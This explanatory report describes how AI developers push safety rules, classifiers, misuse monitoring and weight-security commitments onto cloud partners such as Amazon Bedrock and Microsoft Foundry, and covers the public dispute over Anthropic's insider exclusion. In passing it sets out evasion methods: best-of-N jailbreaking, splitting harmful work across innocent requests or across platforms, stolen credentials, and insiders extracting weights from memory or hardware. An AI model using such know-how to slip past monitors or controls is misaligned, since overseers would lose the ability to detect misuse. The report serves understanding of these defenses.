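# How AI companies extend safety rules to cloud providers and technology partners

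## Who is in the AI supply chain and what has to pass between them

The AI supply chain is the set of companies whose hardware, software and services are used to train an AI model and deliver it to users. Developers (companies that train models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) seldom do all of this alone. Many rent the computers they train on and sell access to their models through other companies' cloud services, and other businesses build the models into their own products.

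Developers also set safety rules. They forbid certain uses, filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse and guard the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the other protections. But a rule that Anthropic writes has no effect on a server that Amazon runs unless Amazon applies it there. So developers need outside companies to adopt their rules, and some of those companies are large enough to set conditions in return.

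### The parties

The chain starts with the chip maker, most often Nvidia, whose processors do the computation. Compute providers put the chips in data centers and rent out the capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for developing and running AI, and argues that governments could use them to check on developers. The definition leaves out services that offer ready-made models, which are called cloud platforms here. The main cloud platforms for Anthropic's Claude models are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Their customers send text to a model and pay for the answer, without handling the chips or the model's weights.

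Many of those customers are companies that build Claude into their own products, such as a coding tool, a legal research product or a help desk. The people who use those products are the end users. "Partner" is a looser word for any outside company that hosts, resells, tests, supplies or builds on a developer's model.

One company can hold several of these roles at once. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, sells Claude on Bedrock, has invested in Anthropic, and competes with it by offering its own models. Nvidia makes chips that run Claude in Microsoft's data centers and uses AI agents daily in its own work, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Ties like these had already drawn the attention of US and UK competition authorities when Heim and colleagues wrote. They also matter for safety rules, because a developer that wants to discipline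 its cloud host may be dealing with a company that is also its supplier, shareholder and rival.

### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a software company has built an assistant for network engineers on Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that became available on Bedrock on September 1, 2026. An engineer at one of the company's clients asks the assistant about a suspicious file.

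After a developer delivers a model, Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies the developer's software into a "Model Deployment Account", according to the *Data protection* page of AWS's Bedrock manual. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, one per developer in each region, and the developers cannot enter them. Anthropic therefore keeps the original weights but does not see the logs or prompts, while AWS holds a working copy of the weights.

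The engineer's question goes first to the software company. That company can read it, store it, add instructions to it, and close the engineer's account. In most setups, it is the only company in the chain that knows who the engineer is. AWS receives the traffic of all the software company's users through one business account.

The request then reaches Bedrock, where Fable 5.1 works only for customers who have switched on a setting that lets AWS keep and review their prompts and answers. Under any stricter setting, Bedrock returns an error, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The same rule covers Fable 5.2, which followed in November. Bedrock also screens images for child sexual abuse material, and AWS may report what it finds to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

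The next component is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Fable 5.1 includes classifiers for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and refuses substantially more often than earlier Claude models, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic supplies the classifiers, but AWS presumably runs them, since Anthropic has no access to the deployment accounts. The classifiers can be separated from the model, so whoever operates the model also has to keep them on. When AWS (2026) announced the original Fable 5 in June, it described Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of customers could use, as the same model without those classifiers.

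If the classifier blocks the engineer's question, the software company gets back a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories as cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a catch-all for other breaches of the usage policy (the developer's contractual list of forbidden uses). The category on competing models protects Anthropic's business more than the public. Anthropic charges for refused biology requests on every platform so that mass attempts to get past the filter cost money. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests refused before any output, apparently because the cyber filter blocks more innocent work.

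So the software company is the first to learn of a blocked request, if someone there checks. The block is ambiguous, because an engineer examining malware for good reasons can trigger the same filter as an attacker.

On Bedrock, AWS would probably be the first to notice misuse that spreads over many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. No single request reveals the attack, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the main reason for keeping records. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks over it, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS can email the software company to ask for an explanation, and can suspend the company if it breaks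 the rules or doesn't reply.

Anthropic does not receive the content, but it may receive some metadata. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reported that AWS's terms of June 16, 2026 allow AWS to notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Claude models. Under earlier terms for Bedrock, AWS told Anthropic how much a customer used the service, or that someone had submitted harmful content, without passing on the content. Anthropic also has a contractual right to suspend the software company, though on Bedrock it presumably depends on AWS to carry out the suspension.

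Customers who qualify for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program can have zero data retention through December 31, 2026, in which case AWS has no 30-day record of their traffic to search. The real-time classifiers still apply to them, according to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models with extra safeguards.

These arrangements differ by platform. Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, even for the models that run on Microsoft's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Flagged content from those models stays in Microsoft's cloud, but Anthropic reviews it, and the classifier scores go to Anthropic's systems. The Fable models on Foundry run entirely on Anthropic's infrastructure. Besides Bedrock, AWS sells Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the cloud provider on Bedrock as the "data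 processor", the company that handles the customer's data on the customer's behalf. On Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, the data processor is Anthropic. Google offers one version of Claude under each arrangement.

The companies allowed to read a prompt can also change within months. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers that the required setting would share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) contrasted this with every earlier model on the platform. AWS now reviews the content itself and shares none of it with model developers.

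### Rules, tools and incident protocols

Three different things have to travel along this chain.

Rules set out each company's obligations and the prohibitions that apply to everyone. They include usage policies, lists of countries where a developer allows its models to be used, retention periods, and security standards for the buildings and computers that hold the weights. Anthropic states as a principle that the policies for its most capable models "follow the model" onto every platform that offers it.

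The tools for applying the rules are classifiers, monitoring systems, and tests that look for weaknesses before and after release. The developer doesn't have to supply all of them. Google runs its own filter for child sexual abuse images on requests to Claude, separate from the filters that ship with Anthropic's models, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

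An incident protocol is an agreed set of steps for detecting, stopping, reporting and repairing a failure. The simplest are a line or two in a contract. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a business customer that believes someone has broken into its account to tell Anthropic promptly, and require Anthropic to make reasonable efforts to give written notice when it suspends a service.

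The three are worth separating because one can arrive without the others. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud required customers to obey Anthropic's usage policy, but gave Anthropic only usage data such as volumes, with no prompts or answers. The rule applied on Google's platform, but Anthropic itself lacked most of the means of checking whether customers followed it. In the network engineer example, suppose the classifier blocks a hundred questions in one night. The rule and the tool have both worked, but if nobody has agreed who calls whom, the refusals may go unnoticed in the software company's logs until after the weekend.

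### Four levers

AI companies most often rely on contract terms to get partners to follow their safety rules. Anthropic, for example, may suspend a business customer whose own users break the usage policy.

Technical access controls work even if nobody reads the contract. For example, Bedrock rejects every Fable 5.1 request from an account that has not accepted review. These controls also take effect before harm occurs, while a contract mostly offers remedies afterwards.

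Developers and customers both have commercial power because either can withdraw, and customers' objections can change a safety rule. A developer can keep its best model off a platform. Customers can restrict their own use of a model, as Microsoft did with Fable 5 over the 30-day retention rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. After wider complaints, Anthropic offered storage that the customer controls, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported.

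Laws can bind companies that have not agreed to any terms. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic announced on June 12, 2026 that a US export-control order had cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Fable 5 became unavailable on every cloud platform that month, including Amazon's.

### Why a contract stops at its signatories

A contract can impose duties only on those who agreed to it, a rule that lawyers in common-law countries call privity of contract. If Anthropic has a contract with the software company, and the software company has one with the engineer's firm, Anthropic ordinarily has no contract claim against the engineer, whatever the engineer does with Claude.

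Safety rules usually pass down the chain through flow-down clauses, which oblige a company that signs to impose the same duties on its own customers or suppliers. The 2024 terms for Google's cloud required the customer to use "reasonable efforts" to make its own users comply with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's current terms are firmer and allow the customer "and its Users" to use the service only if they comply. For Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have also required the customer to tell its users that Anthropic's policies apply to them.

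Firmer wording still does not make the engineer a signatory. It has force because the software company is responsible for everything that happens under its account and can lose the service over one user's breach. If an outsider sues Anthropic because of that breach, the software company has to defend Anthropic and pay the judgment. Each side's liability is ordinarily capped at twelve months of fees, but the cap does not apply to this duty. A company that could lose that much has reason to write the usage policy into its own customer contracts and to monitor its users. Anthropic cannot see the prompts on Bedrock, so it is poorly placed to check how well the company monitors them.

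Developers can also shorten the chain. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, so the software company accepts Anthropic's terms directly. (AWS is the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same platform.) Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to resell Claude without its express approval, which keeps unknown middlemen out of the chain.

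AWS needs its own agreement with Anthropic, and one of its duties is public. AWS writes that some developers require Amazon to carry out human review "as a condition of access to their models". AWS cannot read customers' prompts without their permission, so to meet Anthropic's requirement it needs the software company to give that permission by turning on the Bedrock setting.

Service cut-offs pass down the chain in the same way. If a vendor stops supplying something Anthropic needs to serve a customer, Anthropic may suspend that customer, and under its Bedrock terms it owes the customer nothing for the loss.

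## Protecting model weights in a partner's data center: Anthropic's rule and the dispute over it

If someone stole the copy of Claude's weights that AWS keeps for Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor AWS could cut off the thief's access by suspending an account. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy included a rule about such copies, but its current policy does not. Between the two policies, a public dispute arose over whether Anthropic was keeping its promises.

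### The third-party environments criterion

The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, required stronger protection for more capable models. Anthropic had to apply all of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to any model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

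ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which addresses misuse by the model's users, and a security standard, which addresses theft of the weights. Both end with the same criterion, "Third-party environments", which requires Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even when a model runs in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

A partner could therefore use other methods, as long as the result met the standard. The duty fell on Anthropic alone, which had to produce a document but did not have to publish it or inspect the partner's data centers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, had to decide whether Anthropic had met the standard. If it had not, Anthropic had to restrict the model's deployment and the training of stronger ones. The officer also had to review major contracts ("i.e.,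 deployment partnerships") for consistency with the policy.

The security standard promises protection against some attackers and leaves out others:

| Kind of attacker | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal and political groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations | About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws |
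| Companies | Corporate espionage teams | Any company that belongs to those ten |
| States | Programs that use broad, untargeted methods | Programs that target Anthropic specifically |
| Insiders | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and those working for a state |

The exclusion of insiders was new. Until May 14, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. It therefore held that the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much.

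### What Anthropic required of partners

Later that month Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

Two of these measures protect the weights directly. Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights fill terabytes, this limit makes them slow to steal. At 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes takes more than 18 days, which gives a security team time to notice.

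Two summary tables each have one entry on partners' clouds. In the deployment entry, Anthropic wrote that the same real-time classifiers and access rules apply everywhere, but that the technical details of later monitoring for misuse differ somewhat. In the security entry, it wrote that partners "must implement equivalent security controls", such as multi-factor login, code review by several people, role-based access, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs, and tests by hired hackers.

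This goes further than the criterion because it states what the partner must do. But Anthropic did not explain how it checks that a partner complies, whether the contract includes the list, or what happens if a partner doesn't comply. The audits it described covered its own security program. The examples for partners do not include the limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic considered its most unusual control.

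### The argument on LessWrong

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would join Amazon and Google in hosting Claude. The same day, Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy, because weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, with no stated exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was sold in so many of these companies' cloud regions that its weights had to be in ordinary data centers, which lack the precautions of those built for secret government work. With an executive's backing, he argued, an espionage team at one of these companies could reach the machines, alter the access logs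 and read the weights out of memory.

He thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year at about 6%. He also did not find Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He objected that the policy promised something Anthropic could not deliver, which made its other promises harder to rely on.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. Clinton would not discuss particular partners. The reply addressed a slightly different question, because two data centers with identical controls can still differ in how well they resist the building's owner. In a follow-up, Clinton pointed to the May 14 exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

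Another Anthropic employee relied on that exclusion from the start, saying it put the threat out of scope. On this view, anyone with authorized access is an insider, whoever employs them, so a cloud executive who can access the weights is a sophisticated insider. The employee also doubted that executives would approve a theft from a business partner. For models at this level, the main worry was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and security that stops most opportunistic attackers would be enough against them.

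Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the wider reading would enlarge the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. The employee thought that estimate was far too high, because few people at the partners have authorized access to the weights. Habryka then pointed to the policy's wording, which refers to access to *systems that process* weights. A data center manager can have that access without being authorized to access the weights. The employee agreed that the wording was broader than what they had in mind and could not explain why. They had already offered to push for clearer text in the next version. Neither persuaded the other about whether Anthropic was in breach of the policy.

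### Which reading fits the policy

The text supports Habryka's reading of "insider". Anthropic attached its definition of insider risk to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. When it explained the May 2025 change, it wrote about the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. Its baseline security standard covers vendors under "supply chain" and insider risk under "workforce".

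Anthropic's position also has some support. The company defines a sophisticated insider by which systems a person can reach, without mentioning their employer. It also required partners to have protections against insiders, so it was already thinking of partners' staff as potential insiders, but that does not show that it meant to exclude them from the standard.

The larger difficulty for Anthropic is that its defense works only if "sophisticated insider" includes anyone with access to the machines. Under that definition, Anthropic had not promised to protect the weights from a large number of workers at three companies that compete with it. If the term includes only people with authorized access to the weights, the promise did extend to protection against those workers, and Anthropic was obliged to document its case that they could not get the weights out.

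Anthropic might have done better to rely on a different exclusion. The standard excludes about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources and can build attacks from undiscovered flaws. Habryka argued that this exclusion didn't cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they would need no such attack to steal from their own data centers and because a list that included them would run well past ten. But Anthropic described the excluded actors by their abilities, regardless of the method they choose, and these companies plausibly have those abilities. The Anthropic employees who replied did not make this argument.

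None of this establishes a breach, because Habryka inferred the state of the data centers from public lists of regions and general industry practice, and Anthropic may have negotiated better protection than ordinary customers get. Anthropic has not published the document the criterion required, which would presumably settle the matter.

### What hardware can and cannot protect

Whether someone inside a data center could extract the weights depends partly on how well they are protected while the model is running. Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or moving across a network. But to answer a prompt, the chips have to calculate with the weights, and calculating on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model, so the machine has to decrypt them while it works.

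Confidential computing uses hardware isolation to limit where the decrypted weights exist. The processor sets aside an area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and encrypts what it stores in memory with a key that stays inside the chip. In a check called attestation, the hardware sends the owner of the weights a signed record of the software it is running, and the owner releases the key to the weights only if the record matches an approved version.

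A well-built system of this kind can stop a curious administrator, malware in the operating system, another customer on the same machine, or someone who steals a disk. It is weaker against someone who can open the server and work undisturbed, because they can attach probes to the memory, tamper with the power supply to cause errors that leak data, or exploit a flaw in the chip. Limits on outgoing network traffic do not help if the attacker takes the hardware out of the building.

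Attestation also depends on who approves the software. If a cloud company writes and signs it, a valid record shows Anthropic only that the cloud company's own software is running.

In the LessWrong thread, another commenter defended the cloud companies by pointing to AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software that separate customers' virtual machines from AWS and from each other. AWS says that with Nitro, none of its staff can access customers' data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

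Keeping infrastructure staff out of a customer's machine helps less on Bedrock, because the customer holding Claude's weights is AWS's own Bedrock team. AWS makes a similar claim of "zero operator access" for Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock, and that claim is closer to what Anthropic needs.

Both designs protect well against a rogue technician. They protect less well in Habryka's scenario, where the company itself decides to take the weights, because AWS designs the system and could change it. AWS has already built an open exception for prompts, which lets staff review flagged Fable 5.1 traffic.

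Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what secure processing in a data center would require, which he took as a sign that existing data centers fell short. His inference is reasonable, but a company can also publish a design it has already partly implemented.

### How the criterion disappeared

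Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on published assessments called Risk Reports. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments".

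The third-party environments criterion no longer appears in the main text or appendices of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and is the newest version Anthropic lists. Anthropic did not list the removal in the changelog. It most likely dropped the criterion in the February rewrite, since the entries for the four later updates cover other changes.

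A small part of the earlier rule may survive, because Anthropic still commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which in May 2025 included equivalent controls at partners. But Anthropic also writes that specifics may change, and it no longer has to document how a model meets the standard in a partner's environment.

Anthropic's version 3.4 keeps the officer's review of major contracts, but describes them as "e.g., deployment partnerships" instead of version 2.2's "i.e., deployment partnerships". The review could therefore cover other agreements, such as the one under which Anthropic uses SpaceX's data centers. However, the officer checks contracts for consistency with the policy, which no longer has a rule about partners' environments. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

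One of Anthropic's new industry-wide recommendations, which applies directly to Habryka's scenario, is that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, companies should protect their weights even against insiders with the highest level of access, including their own chief executives. Companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the other members could stop treating them as threats. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

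### What the 2026 risk reports disclose

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, came out in February. It lists ten notable controls on the weights and doesn't mention partners in describing any of them. But it also lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which both need ASL-3 protection, as available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

Some of the ten controls are hard to apply as written in a partner's data center. For example, only devices that Anthropic manages may log in to systems containing the weights, but on Bedrock, AWS staff run those systems. Another control keeps weights from being copied to storage outside "our security perimeter", but Anthropic does not specify whether that perimeter includes a partner's data center.

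The report came about three months after the LessWrong argument and did not resolve who counts as an insider. Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, without mentioning partners' staff. In May 2025 it had justified excluding sophisticated insiders by arguing that the threat did not warrant the protection, but now it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is more candid and closer to what Habryka had suspected.

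Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about AI-assisted hacking drove changes throughout the document, including in the appendix on weight security, although hacking is not one of the policy's four main threats. That concern weakens Anthropic's reasoning from May 2025, when it played down theft because the weapons threat depended on many people getting an unguarded model. A single thief could do serious damage with a model that is good at breaking into computers.

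The August report also gives a reason to be cautious about Clinton's assurance that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Clinton gave the assurance in the middle of that period. Anthropic missed the gap for months on its own platforms, and it can see less of what happens in accounts on Bedrock, although the gap did not involve a partner's cloud or stolen weights.

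Under the current policy, Anthropic may redact details about partners from its public reports to meet contractual obligations or to protect sensitive information about organizations it works with. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on the policy, can request an external review, in which the reviewer would see nearly everything. The blogger Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

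## Usage terms and misuse monitoring on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure

Securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model through its normal interface. To address such misuse, a developer depends on the terms the customer has accepted and on someone checking for violations. On a cloud platform, the cloud company often does the checking and sometimes also writes the terms.

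Foundry is the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that offers AI models. Microsoft sells some of these models itself, including ones from OpenAI, xAI and Meta, and monitors how customers use them. Anthropic sells and runs Claude on Foundry. On Bedrock, Anthropic also sells Claude, but AWS runs it and monitors for misuse.

### Whose rules bind the customer

A company that uses Claude on Bedrock has to follow two sets of rules. Anthropic's terms incorporate its usage policy and its list of supported countries. AWS adds its own Responsible AI Policy, which covers other companies' models as well as Amazon's. The policy bans disinformation, unlawful tracking and deliberate attempts to get around safety filters, among other things (AWS, 2025).

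AWS's terms and the developer's can differ. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the developer's policy before building, because developers take different positions on uses such as surveillance and predictive policing. Where an exception is possible, the customer has to get it from the developer. So Anthropic still decides what its policy allows, even though AWS does the monitoring.

For the models it sells itself, Microsoft relies mainly on its own code of conduct, which applies to all customers of its AI services and to the applications they build. Some developers' rules also apply. Customers who use xAI's models also accept xAI's acceptable use policy. For Meta's Llama models, Microsoft names Meta as a "third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce" the extra terms. Lawyers often use such a clause to get around privity of contract, the rule that only the parties to a contract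 can enforce it. The clause lets Meta enforce its terms against customers who sign only with Microsoft.

Either AWS or Anthropic can suspend a Claude customer on Bedrock, and AWS can act on a breach of Anthropic's terms as well as its own. Microsoft can suspend customers of the models it sells. Customers who use Claude on Foundry accept Anthropic's terms, which let Anthropic suspend them. Microsoft refers these customers to Anthropic's documentation on screening for harmful content.

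The public terms allow the platforms to share some information with model developers but do not require them to report misuse. In its service terms of May 2026, AWS reserved the right to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, excluding the content. A month earlier, AWS had written that it might share anonymized classifier results, from which Anthropic could have learned how much misuse there was but not which customer to suspend. On Foundry, Microsoft gives Anthropic the contact details and usage volumes of Claude customers, mainly so that Anthropic can contact them. According to its privacy documentation, Microsoft does not give OpenAI or the other developers access to prompts sent to the models it sells. The private contracts between the companies may require more.

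Customers have to pass some duties on to their own users. AWS's policy also forbids customers to "allow others" to misuse a model, so a software company that ignores what its users do can itself be in breach. Under the May 2026 terms, customers must give their users adequate privacy notices and get any consent needed to store their data. A software company that turns on review for Fable 5.1 may therefore have to warn its clients that Amazon staff could read their prompts. Anthropic also requires customers to tell users not to rely on Claude's factual claims without checking them.

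Checks on new customers are light. A company must submit a one-time usage form before it first uses Claude on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Submitting the form from the company's main account gives every other account in the organization access to Claude. After that, both AWS and Anthropic can ask the customer what it is using the model for, and Anthropic can also ask the customer to verify its identity.

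### From a flagged prompt to a suspended account

Microsoft describes its monitoring in more detail than AWS does. Classifiers check each prompt and answer for harmful content and rate its severity. A second system then scores the customer's behavior over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to be producing it on purpose. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.

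Microsoft may then review a sample of the flagged prompts and answers. By default, another AI model does the review, and the monitoring system does not store what that model reads. If the result of the automated review is too uncertain, or the review is not working, a Microsoft employee may read the material. The employee must use a specially secured computer with a manager's approval, and can look up only prompts that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. For models that customers deploy in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers are also located there.

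If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Microsoft says the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but that severe or repeated abuse can lead straight to suspension or termination.

AWS also uses classifiers to detect misuse on Bedrock, then emails the customer and may suspend access, but it does not promise a chance to fix the problem. In April 2026, AWS still described its abuse detection as "fully automated" and wrote that Bedrock did not store prompts or answers. For the Fable models, AWS now stores both and uses human review, though its manual is inconsistent about how much its staff may read. AWS limits human review to traffic that the classifiers flag in the section on abuse detection, but writes in the section on data retention that it may review the data "on any request".

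### How long the platforms keep prompts

The amount of stored data depends on the developer and the model as well as the platform:

| Models | What the platform keeps | For how long | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing, apart from suspected child sexual abuse images | No period given | Not needed |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except its gpt-oss models | Traffic that classifiers flag | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers can ask for zero retention |
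| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Models that Microsoft sells on Azure | Prompts and answers for human review | 30 days, according to a 2025 forum answer | Approved customers of a Microsoft account team or eligible program |

Microsoft's privacy documentation for these models gives no retention period. The figure in the table comes from an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), which is weaker evidence than a contract or a manual.

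Microsoft has an exemption, called "modified abuse monitoring", for customers who handle highly confidential data or data they have no right to let Microsoft store and read. Once Microsoft approves a customer, it stops storing prompts for abuse monitoring and its employees stop reading them. Automated checks may continue. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Customers can confirm that storage is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting in their Azure account is "false".

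Microsoft acknowledges that it may detect misuse less accurately without human review. It exempts only customers it already knows from this review and sets stricter conditions for some advanced models. Customers need separate approval to turn off the content filters, but anyone may adjust the filters' sensitivity.

### The dispute over stored prompts

A platform can catch some repeated misuse without storing prompts. For example, a running count is enough to reveal an account that triggers a classifier 500 times in a night. But an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. The classifiers flag none of them, so a platform that keeps only flagged traffic has no record of them to examine later.

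Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives another reason for keeping all Fable traffic. Some attackers use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and they are hard to spot without a record of normal traffic. This reasoning strongly supports keeping some record, but the need for 30 days of it is harder to judge because Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on how much misuse the stored records have revealed.

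Many companies had chosen Bedrock because it kept their prompts away from model developers. At its launch, Fable 5 required the "provider_data_share" setting, which removed that advantage. The security research firm Securosis wrote that Bedrock was no longer neutral and that "the broker is now a passthrough". It also noted that the requirement came from Anthropic, not AWS.

Anthropic changed its own terms to match. In its June 2026 service terms, Anthropic had stated that the technology for hosting Claude on Bedrock gave it no access to customers' content. In another version, it added a clause on "Covered Models" that allowed it to keep and review data from these models even when customers used them through a cloud platform. The clause overrode any zero-retention promise Anthropic had already made to a customer.

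At launch, Anthropic's policy was to keep flagged material beyond 30 days, for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Microsoft restricted its own use of Fable 5 over the retention rule. It also stores Azure customers' prompts for abuse monitoring, but only if they are flagged.

Foundry customers had a related complaint that content flagged by Anthropic's safeguards could leave Azure, even when Claude ran on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft's documentation allowed this in exceptional cases, InfoQ (2026) reported in July. According to Anthropic's own documentation, however, flagged content stays in Microsoft's cloud. Customers also could not keep the processing of Claude requests in Europe. InfoQ quoted a practitioner whose client, "a big Dutch bank", did not allow its staff to use Claude through Foundry.

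AWS then moved the review in-house. On September 2, 2026, the day after Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock, ConductAtlas recorded that AWS had deleted the passage about transferring customers' content to Anthropic from its terms. The replacement setting is called "aws_review". AWS also applied the new rule to its coding tool, Kiro, where it may now keep and review what users write when using certain models.

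### How aws_review works

Bedrock has four retention settings, from strictest to most permissive: "none", "default", "aws_review" and "provider_data_share". Each model has a minimum setting, which is "aws_review" for the Fable models.

A customer can choose a setting for a whole account or a single project, and the project's setting takes priority. A company could therefore allow AWS staff to review one research project and keep zero retention everywhere else. Turning on aws_review does not expose other models' traffic. If the same project uses Claude Opus 4.8, Bedrock still stores nothing from that model.

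A company's compliance department can also forbid the setting throughout the organization. Its engineers then could not use Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, even if they were willing to accept the review themselves. Because privacy officers can in effect veto the model, Anthropic and AWS have a commercial reason to satisfy them.

Customers who accepted the old provider_data_share setting in June can keep it and still use the Fable models. AWS says it does not currently share their content with any developer, but the setting grants broader permission than they need, and AWS recommends switching to aws_review where possible.

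Moving the review to AWS solved much of the customers' privacy problem but somewhat weakened monitoring, because Anthropic sees misuse on its own service and on Foundry, while AWS sees it on Bedrock. If an attacker splits an operation between the platforms, each company has only part of the record. The metadata that AWS may share could help connect the parts, but presumably only if something in one part already looks suspicious.

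### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Some customers cannot accept even review by AWS. Banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may see particular records, and giving another company access can mean notifying clients and rewriting contracts. Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still keeps the stored record but lets the customer hold it.

The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. The systems send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate it. No Anthropic employee has to read the content. Anthropic does not charge for the service,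 but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

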